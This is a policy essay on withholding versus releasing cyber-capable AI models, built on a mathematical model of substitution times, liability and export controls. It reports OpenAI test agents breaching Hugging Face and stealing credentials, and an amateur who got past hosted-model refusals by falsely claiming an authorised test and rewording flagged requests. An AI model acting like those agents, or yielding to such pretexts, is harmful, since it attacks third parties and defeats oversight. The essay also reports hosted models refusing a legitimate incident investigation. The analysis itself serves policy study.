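For now, developers decide who gets access, though the US government sometimes intervenes. It once issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on Anthropic's website. But by August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to more defenders. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also sells a code-scanning product, so a security firm with a rival product may have to ask a competitor for permission to use the best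 tools.

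## When withholding a model helps and when it backfires

Limiting access to an AI model makes both attackers and defenders look for substitutes. This works well if attackers have to wait much longer than defenders for a good one. It can backfire if a spy agency gets a similar model within weeks while a hospital's software supplier is still applying for access. The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this concern into a mathematical model. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the quantities, but it shows which facts each side of the dispute needs to support its case.

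### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected by the decision into three groups:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for substitutes. They can steal weights, buy access through middlemen, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release.
- **Opportunistic attackers** use whatever is cheap and easy, so there are more of them when the public has access.
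- **Dispersed defenders** are the many independent maintainers and organisations that each protect different software, often with little money.

The developer has already trained the model and chooses one of four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model | What Commey assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users or users of a hosted service | Little opportunistic misuse, but few defenders reached |
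| Defender-first release | Selected defenders, then everyone after a set window | Public weights come with safeguards |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, at once | Sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards, but many opportunistic ones are deterred |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, at once | Fewest obstacles for honest and dishonest users |

Anthropic and OpenAI don't quite follow any of these policies. They have given their strongest security models to a growing number of defenders without planning to publish the weights. In the model used to compare these policies, selected defenders provide more than twice the reach of controlled access, but only as a stage before publication. The comparison therefore can't rank a defender programme that keeps growing and never leads to publishing the weights.

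### Who waits longer

A group's substitution time is how long it needs to get another model that is good enough for the same task. This time depends on the task, because a model that can find the missing check on a clinic's website may be useless for attacking a browser.

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute for the withheld model has the same chance of finding one each month. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of *s* a year, they wait 1/*s* years on average, and dispersed defenders, whose rate is *d*, wait 1/*d* years. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates add up. For example, if theft would take two years on average and a foreign release one year, the rates are 0.5 and 1, so the average wait is 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Security that made theft impossible would lengthen that wait only to a year.

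To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one has a usable model and counts later years for less, at a discount rate *r*. A group that gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it has discounted access worth exp(−*rT*)/*r*. The average of exp(−*rT*), for a group with substitution rate *s*, is *s*/(*s* + *r*). So the attackers' average discounted access under restriction is

*A* = *s* / [*r*(*s* + *r*)]

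The expression for defenders' access is the same, with *d* in place of *s*. It always rises with the rate, so attackers have more access than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. This first result means that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

The table uses the rates from Commey's baseline and a discount rate of 0.35.

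| | Sophisticated attackers | Dispersed defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Share of full discounted access they still get | 73% | 67% |
| Chance of still having no substitute after a year | 39% | 50% |

Restriction reduces attackers' access by 27% compared with an immediate release, and defenders' access by 33%. This favors attackers only on average, because with these rates defenders still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

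It is plausible, but not certain, that attackers find substitutes for a withheld model faster than defenders do. Commey shows that a group searches harder for a substitute when it has more to gain or when searching is easier. An extortion gang can earn millions from a good hacking model, while a volunteer maintainer earns nothing from one. But a defender can sometimes get a model by applying for it, which a wanted criminal can't easily do.

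### Why this does not settle the matter

Releasing a model could do more harm than good even if, without it, every defender would wait longer than every spy agency for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers might gain more from the release than either group, because most of them would never have found a substitute.

The last row of the table shows that, after one year, a release gives the model to the 39% of sophisticated attackers, 50% of defenders and close to 100% of opportunistic attackers who would otherwise still lack one.

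Whether these gains make for a good decision depends on how much harm each group causes or prevents with the model. Suppose full access lets sophisticated attackers do 10 units of harm a year, lets defenders prevent 12, and lets opportunistic attackers do 2. At the one-year mark, release prevents an extra 6.0 units of harm, while sophisticated attackers do an extra 3.9 and opportunistic attackers an extra 2, so release reduces total harm by 0.1 units. If opportunistic attackers could do 4 units of harm instead, release would increase total harm by 1.9 units, even though sophisticated attackers would still find substitutes faster than defenders.

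The same model may also be more useful to attackers than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against the attackers' 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders, even when the model is equally useful to both.

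The attackers' speed does matter for the choice between open release and controlled access. Under open release, sophisticated attackers have the model from the first day, so their substitution rate affects only how much harm they do under control. The faster they are, the less control achieves. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of open release over control is

*G* + *K* × *s*/(*s* + *r*)

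where *G* is the advantage if attackers never find a substitute, and *K* is how much it improves if they have one immediately. Suppose *G* is −2 and *K* is 3, with the same discount rate of 0.35. The two policies are then equal when *s* is 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months. If attackers would need longer than that, control is better, and if they would be quicker, release is better.

There may be no such break-even point. If *G* were −4, release would still be worse by 1 even if every spy agency already had an equivalent model. That could happen if opportunistic attackers did a lot of damage, or if the developer gave great weight to being unable to recall the model.

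### The chance of a real head start

In the model, a defender-first release succeeds if the selected defenders install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which they do so, *s* the attackers' substitution rate and *t* the length of the window in years. Commey gives the chance of success as

[*m*/(*m* + *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)]

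The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. The second is the chance that at least one of these happens before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*s* = 4), and the window lasts one year. The chance that defenders finish first within the window is 0.111 × 0.989, or 11%. A longer window would hardly help, because even an infinite one gives only one chance in nine.

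Suppose, as a more favourable case, that attackers need 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between open and closed models. This makes *s* about 2.18. If defenders deploy at Commey's baseline rate of 2.5 a year, they take 4.8 months on average, and a six-month window succeeds 48% of the time. The table compares this with other cases.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of a head start |
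|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 48% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 12 months | 53% |
| 2.4 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 68% |
| 4.8 months | 12 months | 6 months | 59% |
| 24 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 14% |

Doubling the window adds only 5 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 20. A developer that wants its head start to work should therefore focus more on helping defenders install fixes than on negotiating a longer delay. The last row may better describe volunteer maintainers, since the open-source backlog from Project Glasswing would take nearly four years to clear, which implies an average wait of about two years.

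Commey warns that the 5.5-month lag between release dates is only a proxy for the time an attacker needs to get a working substitute. An attacker may be able to steal or jailbreak the original model sooner, or may have to wait longer if the new open model is too expensive to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) for Kimi K3, so most people who could download the weights on the day it published them could not run the model.

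The result also depends on the assumption that attackers have the same chance of finding a substitute each month until they find one. With an average wait of 5.5 months, they have a 17% chance of finding one in the first month. If they all got one exactly 5.5 months after defenders got access, the chance of a successful head start would be 68% instead of 48%. A rival's planned release is probably closer to this fixed delay, while a theft could happen at any time.

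Even a successful head start helps only the defenders who took part. The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out faulty patches and leaks from recipients. Commey therefore proposes tying public release to results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered, rather than to a date.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, has tried something similar on a small scale. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. Defenders get a list of flaws this way, but not the model itself. The benefit depends on how many of the organisations installed fixes before the weights came out.

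### Testing the four policies

Commey then compares all four policies in a simulation. Each policy's score is the benefit of ordinary use minus the harm from attacks and any lasting losses. Harm rises more than proportionally as attackers get further ahead of defenders.

With the baseline values, a defender-first release scores −1.07, safeguarded open weights −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The best window is 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two years and cautions against treating its length as a recommendation.

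The baseline is one guess, so Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 different combinations of 13 inputs, including both groups' substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment. The reference ranges for these inputs are his main choice, and the wide ranges let every input vary further.

| Policy | Share of points where it is best, reference ranges | Wide ranges |
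|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access is best at only 7.7% of the points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. The share for controlled access more than quadruples from the narrow ranges to the wide ones, solely because of the choice of ranges.

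The shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of values tested. Suppose controlled access is best whenever opportunistic misuse exceeds 1. If an analyst tests values spread evenly from 0 to 2, controlled access is best in half the cases. If the range is 0 to 4, it is best in three-quarters of them. To turn such a share into a probability, the analyst would have to know how likely each level of misuse is. The 43.6% is therefore not the chance that open release is the right policy.

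A defender-first release ranked best in 642 cases, but in 118 of them its margin was very small (less than 0.01).

The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. The next table shows how often controlled access is best when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its reference range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' substitution speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
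| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| One-time losses from controlled systems, such as a breach | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Opportunistic misuse affects the result about three times as much as how quickly attackers find a substitute for the withheld model. A debate about how soon China's spies will have their own Mythos therefore leaves out the people who matter most in deciding whether to withhold a model, such as the amateur who would not have attacked a clinic without a free one.

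The good results for safeguarded open weights depend partly on an optimistic assumption in the reference ranges that removable safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. An amateur who doesn't know how to remove a model's refusals can download a copy from which someone else has removed them, so the safeguards might deter hardly anyone. They would deter more people if such copies were hard to find or worked badly.

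The model's assumption that more participants never make defence worse may also be too hopeful. Participants who flood volunteer maintainers with unchecked reports can weaken defence.

### When hosted models refused to help a victim

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, in an incident that shows how restricting models can delay a defender. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines. They then collected passwords and keys, and moved into several of the company's internal systems over a weekend.

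After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models on commercial services. This meant sending them many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

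Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block urgent defensive work, and that a downloaded model can sometimes take the hosted model's place. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often this happens, how long a defender needs to get an exception, or whether the evidence can stay in house. Nobody has repeated the analysis with other models, so we don't know how much of the speed was due to GLM-5.2.

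The case also doesn't show how fast attackers find substitutes. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models during an internal test with reduced safeguards, so no criminal had to download, steal or jailbreak anything. If anything, the case is evidence against assuming that a model is harmless while its developer keeps it private. In Commey's terms, it is a one-time loss from a controlled system, a type of loss that the baseline sets at zero.

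Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because its business is hosting models and its staff could set one up during an attack. A clinic with a part-time technician would have got the same refusals and would probably have had no alternative to the hosted models.

The benefit came from a model that was already public and was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's narrow tasks. This is a good argument for having some capable open-weight models, but a much weaker argument for publishing the next one, because Hugging Face could do the job with a model that was already available.

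The company recommended that defenders test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Commey suggests two alternatives that don't require publishing anything new. Important defenders could keep a private copy of a model behind their own security, or providers could offer an emergency mode to responders who have proved who they are. Approval would have to come in advance, because Anthropic currently aims to grant access for incident-response work within two days, which would use up most of a weekend like the one in July.

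### The open letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies and groups published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and the signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed that day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), leaving Anthropic the only leading developer to decline.

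Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. In Commey's model, this argument makes two claims, that dispersed defenders would otherwise wait too long, and that a wider group of defenders protects more than the same few teams with more computers. The simulation supports the importance of the second claim, since the share of points where safeguarded open weights are best rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the productivity of dispersed defenders increases across its range.

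The letter doesn't estimate that productivity, or how many opportunistic attackers the same models would create. It also concludes, with little argument, that because defenders need comparable models, they need open ones. A defender can get a comparable model through a hosted programme, as long as the programme accepts the defender and the model doesn't refuse the work.

The letter also argues that closed models pose their own risks, because outsiders can't see them fail and a few providers become single points of failure. The attack by OpenAI's agents is a better example of this than anything in the letter.

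Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey points out that a provider of hosted models earns revenue from restriction whether or not it improves security. Open release can help a company sell related products or undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. These interests are a reason to ask both sides for evidence, but they don't show that either is wrong.

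### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He denied ever calling for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

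Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more.

He gave biology as an example. A capable AI model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. Such slow defences correspond to a very low deployment rate *m* in his model. If defenders need three years and attackers three months, even an endless window gives defenders a head start less than 8% of the time.

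Software is different, because a browser maker can fix a flaw and reach most of its users within weeks. The example supports his general point that access can favour attackers, but it doesn't show that this happens in cybersecurity. He would need figures on slow patching to show that, and the clinic that takes months to install a fix would have been a better example. The answer might also depend on the kind of software, with open release helping browser users but hurting users of old hospital equipment.

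Testing before release would be less decisive than Amodei suggests. A test can measure how useful a model is for attacks, but the release decision also depends on how many amateurs would use it and how soon defenders would install their fixes, which a test can't show.

By November Anthropic's tone had hardened. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition." This fits poorly with Amodei's view in July that testing should decide whether open models are riskier. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, so people can also fix them. But fixing the model's flaws doesn't protect a clinic from an attacker who uses an older, unfixed copy to find flaws in the clinic's software.

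### Whether restriction hurts the wrong people

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at Aisle, argues against restriction from the point of view of security teams in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She first gives the best argument she can for restriction, that a capable model reduces the expertise an attack requires, so more people can carry out advanced attacks. In this argument, restriction won't stop a determined state, but it raises costs and slows the spread.

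She objects that security teams need the attackers' skills too, for example to decide what to repair first. She says policymakers wrongly assume that the two sides start from similar positions. Defenders are short of time, people and tools, and have to follow purchasing rules, while attackers seldom worry about budgets. So restriction hurts security teams more than it hinders attackers, and small organisations suffer most because they can't hire people to do the work instead.

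This is the claim that *s* is greater than *d*, and it may well be true, but it doesn't address Baloo's original argument for restriction. That argument was about amateurs who would gain new abilities, while her case against restriction is mostly about attackers who already have plenty of options. Both can be right, in which case the decision depends on how much harm the amateurs would do. Baloo gives no figures for either group.

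She also mentions that open-source projects are flooded with AI-generated reports, and that curl's maintainer had announced a month off from reviewing them. This weakens her case a little, because wider access would presumably bring more such reports. It helps her case only if wider access also gives maintainers enough help to deal with them.

Whichever of the four policies is adopted, she advises security chiefs to plan as though attackers already have capable models, and to invest in faster detection and repair. She expects defenders to gain more in the end, although she thinks attackers have the momentum now.

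### Whether open models have made restriction pointless

A more sweeping objection is that restriction can no longer work. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, on the national-security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." He argues that routine hacking no longer needs the best models, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

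In the model, this means *s* is so high that attackers effectively have a substitute already. Commey treats this case separately. If a state has an equally good model either way, withholding doesn't reduce what that state can do. Withholding is then justified only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection defenders lose. So even if Uren is right about states, restriction could still be worthwhile because it limits misuse by amateurs.

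Researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of an amateur, a young man in Addis Ababa who had used AI to break into at least 14 companies. He carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. He often gave the model only vague instructions and let it find the flaws, write the exploits and collect the data.

But he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are closed, hosted models. He told them he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus flagged nine, and he got round each by rewording it. Uren believes the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job, but nobody tested this on the 14 companies.

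The case is therefore better evidence about weak safeguards on hosted models than about open models. Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access allows only 4% as much opportunistic misuse as open release. That looks low for an ordinary hosted service if one careless beginner could do this much. It may be about right for a programme that checks identities, which would probably have turned him away. If hosted services allow this much misuse, restricting downloads achieves less, and stronger checks on hosted models matter more.

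Calling it "moot" to withhold a model also treats all hacking as one skill. Attackers have substitutes for simple attacks on badly maintained systems, but in July they had no open substitute for difficult attacks on browsers. Kimi K3, which came out three weeks after Uren's article, still never achieved full control in UK AISI and CAISI's browser test.

Substitutes could also start to arrive more slowly. Ding and Anderson report that China's proposed export ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. DeepSeek has since said it may stop releasing the weights of models that reach the frontier in a dangerous area unless it can document a margin of safety, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. If several developers hold back together, *s* falls, and each one's restraint becomes more useful. But DeepSeek would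 judge the margin itself, and one developer that keeps publishing could undo the effect.

### Lessons from encryption controls

Baloo compares restrictions on AI with the limits the United States put on exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s. She says those limits mainly delayed defenders, and she fears restrictions on AI will do the same. She is speaking from recollection and doesn't measure the delay for attackers or defenders.

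The comparison is good in one respect. Both technologies protect honest people, and a border control can stop a law-abiding company more easily than a spy agency. In two other respects it is much weaker:

- **Substitutes were easier to make.** A skilled programmer with a textbook and an ordinary computer could write encryption software. Training a model like Mythos Preview takes a large data centre, so attackers who can't get a copy may have to wait for another developer.
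- **Misuse was less direct.** Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, and extortion gangs use it to lock files, but it doesn't get anyone into a hospital's network. A hacking model does.

In the model, encryption had a high *s* and fairly little opportunistic misuse, the conditions under which restriction does worst. The failure to restrict encryption is therefore weak evidence that restriction would fail for an AI model that is hard to copy and lets amateurs attack strangers.

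Baloo's other example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. She recalls having to explain that vulnerability research is defensive work to keep attack tools off the list. This comparison is closer because those tools, like a hacking model, can help both attackers and defenders. It mostly shows that how the rules are written matters. Researchers in different countries need to send each other exploits to fix a shared flaw, and a licence requirement can delay this. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop researchers from sharing their own findings.

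The US government's order of 12 June 2026 is a newer example. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the country. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, according to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*. As a result, American defenders immediately lost access too.

Security leaders led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also said attackers should be assumed to have similar models, while defenders are bound by policy.

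If these models aren't unique, withholding them does little to stop attackers. But defenders can switch too, so they lose less than the letter implies. The order backfired in Commey's sense only if attackers had substitutes that defenders couldn't use or took longer to get. Defenders probably faced that disadvantage at a company whose rules allowed only approved American services, and less so at one that could run GLM-5.2 itself, as Hugging Face could a month later.

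## Rules and liability for the harm a release does to others

Commey compares release policies by adding up everyone's gains and losses. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has little reason to do the same. It considers its own profit and any harm that comes back to it through lawsuits or lost customers, but ignores most of what its users gain and most of what strangers lose. It can therefore release a model that does more harm than good or withhold one that does more good than harm, and a rule that corrects one of these mistakes can make the other worse.

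### Two mistaken decisions

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Either model would let attackers do 300 units of harm to other people, and its developer would bear 20% of that, or 60 units. The developers differ in how much of the benefit they can turn into profit.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 100 | 20 |
| Further benefit to users | 100 | 400 |
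| Harm to others | 300 | 300 |
| Harm the developer bears | 60 | 60 |
| Developer's result if it publishes | +40 | −40 |
| Society's result if it publishes | −100 | +120 |

The first developer publishes because it gains 40, even though society loses 100. The second would lose 40 by publishing, so it withholds its model and society misses a gain of 120. The second model could be a code checker that thousands of volunteer maintainers would use but few would pay for.

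Making developers bear more of the harm solves only the first problem. The first developer stops publishing once its share of the harm exceeds a third, but the second publishes only if its share is below about 7%, so no single share leads both to the right decision. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes on activities that harm outsiders and bounties for those that benefit them. A government would need both here. If each developer paid for all the harm and received a bounty equal to its users' further benefit, the two developers' results would be −100 and +120, the same as society's.

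A developer may also publish a model when another form of access would be better for society. Suppose the first developer could offer its model as a hosted service, with a profit of 50, a further benefit to users of 80 and harm of 90. Society would gain 40. But if the developer bears only 20% of the harm, it would make 32 from the service and 40 from publishing, so it publishes. If it had to bear all the harm, it would also lose 40 on the hosted service, and would offer nothing.

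### Suing the publisher

Liability makes the developer bear more of the losses from a release by letting victims recover them in court. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the effect depends on the standard courts apply. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still release too many dangerous models. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care, so it has to consider whether to release the model at all.

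A victim who sues over a model's release has to prove that the model contributed to the harm. A clinic that paid a ransom would have to find out which model the gang used, and show that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. Just Security notes that someone who misuses a publicly available model leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. A court could order the provider of a hosted model to produce its logs, but if the gang runs a downloaded copy, only the gang has any logs. Courts are also often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's deliberate crime.

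Suppose the evidence shows a 30% chance that a particular model made an attack on a clinic possible. Civil courts usually require proof that the model more likely than not made the attack possible, so the clinic gets nothing. If every other victim has the same evidence, the publisher pays nothing, even though it caused about 30% of the attacks. Shavell's *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985) shows that making the publisher pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm would give it the right incentive.

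In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court considered a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. For AI models, download counts would be a much worse guide to each developer's share of the harm, because criminals favour some models over others and pass copies around.

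Courts could instead increase the damages in the few cases that victims can prove. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell recommend dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer is held liable. If one victim in five can prove the case, each successful claim should win damages of five times the loss. At one in a hundred, damages would be a hundred times the loss, which few developers could pay.

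Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why someone who can't pay for the full harm they cause has too little reason to prevent it. If the first developer will have only 90 left when the claims arrive, publishing still earns it at least 10, whatever the courts decide. A foreign developer with no assets within the court's reach has even less reason to prevent harm.

Suppliers of vulnerable software are easier to sue, since their customers know who they are. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and can make a manufacturer liable for failing to supply a security update. But it compensates people rather than businesses, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A patient harmed by an attack on a clinic might therefore have a claim, though the clinic would have none for its lost income. The directive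 also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### Charging developers in advance

A tax at publication avoids having to trace each attack and collects the money while the developer still has it. In the first case, the right tax is 240, the part of the harm that the developer doesn't already bear. This number is hard to estimate. Two estimates of the worldwide cost of spam differed by a factor of about twenty, and spam is much easier to study than the future misuse of a new model. If officials set the tax at 30 instead of 240, the first developer would pay it, publish and still gain 10.

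A charge for each harmful use would be more precise, but nobody can count the uses of a downloaded model. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a reason to consider a direct limit instead. When regulators are unsure what control will cost, a limit tends to do better than a tax if harm rises steeply with the amount of an activity. Publishing a model is close to an extreme case of this, because the first upload may make most of the harm possible.

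Compulsory insurance would leave the estimate to insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can weaken incentives to take care if they can't. An insurer could inspect a developer's tests before publication, but could not watch what strangers do with the weights afterwards. Insurers also normally rely on most of their customers not having large losses at the same time, and one model might lead to claims from thousands of clinics in the same month.

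### Paying for repairs

Subsidies for repair don't depend on anyone controlling the model. Once a clinic installs a fix, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw there, whichever model they use and whoever published it.

Varian's work on free riding gives an economic reason for grants. In the earlier example of the shared software library, no firm would pay 30 for an audit that saved it only 9. A grant of 22 would reduce the cost to 8, which is less than the 9 a firm would save, so one firm would have reason to order the audit.

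A software supplier that expects the government to subsidize repairs has less reason to write sound code. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a flaw in a records system used by a thousand clinics, that is probably the supplier. The clinics also have to install the fixes, so a grant should pay for installing them as well as writing them. A repair subsidy also doesn't change the first developer's decision, because the developer still earns 40 by publishing.

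### Tests and licences

Shavell compared lawsuits with advance rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Advance rules work better when the people responsible couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Lawsuits are preferable when those people know more about the risk than a regulator does. Lawsuits also cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Both conditions that favour advance rules apply to published weights. But developers know their own models best, which is a good reason to require testing, as Amodei proposed in July.

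A useful test of a model before open release has to include a copy that skilled people have retrained for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result can still become outdated after release, and the developer can't then tighten the model's safeguards as it could if the model were hosted.

Under a licensing system, a regulator could refuse to allow a model's publication after a bad test result. It would first have to decide which models need a licence. Training computation and model size are easy to measure but poor guides to hacking skill. Tests of that skill are more direct but have to be replaced often, as AISI found with "The Last Ones".

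An export control requires a licence to send technology abroad. Such controls work poorly for weights on a public website, which a foreign user can download with only an internet connection. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because, unlike weights, they can't be copied for free.

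### One publisher is enough

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting. The paper suggests that members defer to the group more than they would on their own judgement. If the five developers published only after a majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 1%.

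Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. Each developer would still have a 10% chance of misjudging a beneficial release, so at least one would veto it 41% of the time. The curse also weakens when developers rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

Competition can produce the same result even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose two countries each have a developer with a similar model. The first publication does 50 units of harm to each country, and the second adds none. If only one developer publishes, its country gains 60 units in sales and influence. If both publish, each country gains 30.

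| | B restrains | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −50, B: +10 |
| **A publishes** | A: +10, B: −50 | A: −20, B: −20 |

Each country does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does, so both end up with −20 when they could have had 0. The airlines face the same problem when screening costs 250. A promise not to publish would need a penalty for breaking it. Compliance would be fairly easy to check because publication is public, but secretly passing weights to a favoured hacking group would be much harder to detect.

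### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes how the draft treats AI.

| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
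| Licence | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities above set benchmarks; weights and other core technology of the largest or leading models |
| Possible automatic licence | Open-sourcing technology that would otherwise need an ordinary licence |
| No control | Technology already in the public domain; use of a restricted model through an online service or app |

The draft would ban some attack tools but license tools that search for flaws. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ban would also cover AI that can escape isolated test environments or copy itself. The division between banned and licensed tools is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because finding flaws and exploiting them take much the same skill.

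A model needs a licence if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk (2026) reports that by 20 October, on available estimates, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, while four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count for the third threshold.

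None of these thresholds measures hacking skill directly. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models are popular with ARTEX users, but all of the company's models have fewer than 2 trillion parameters. V4.1 Flash might still need a licence because of its overall usage, which Colville found was the highest on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models.

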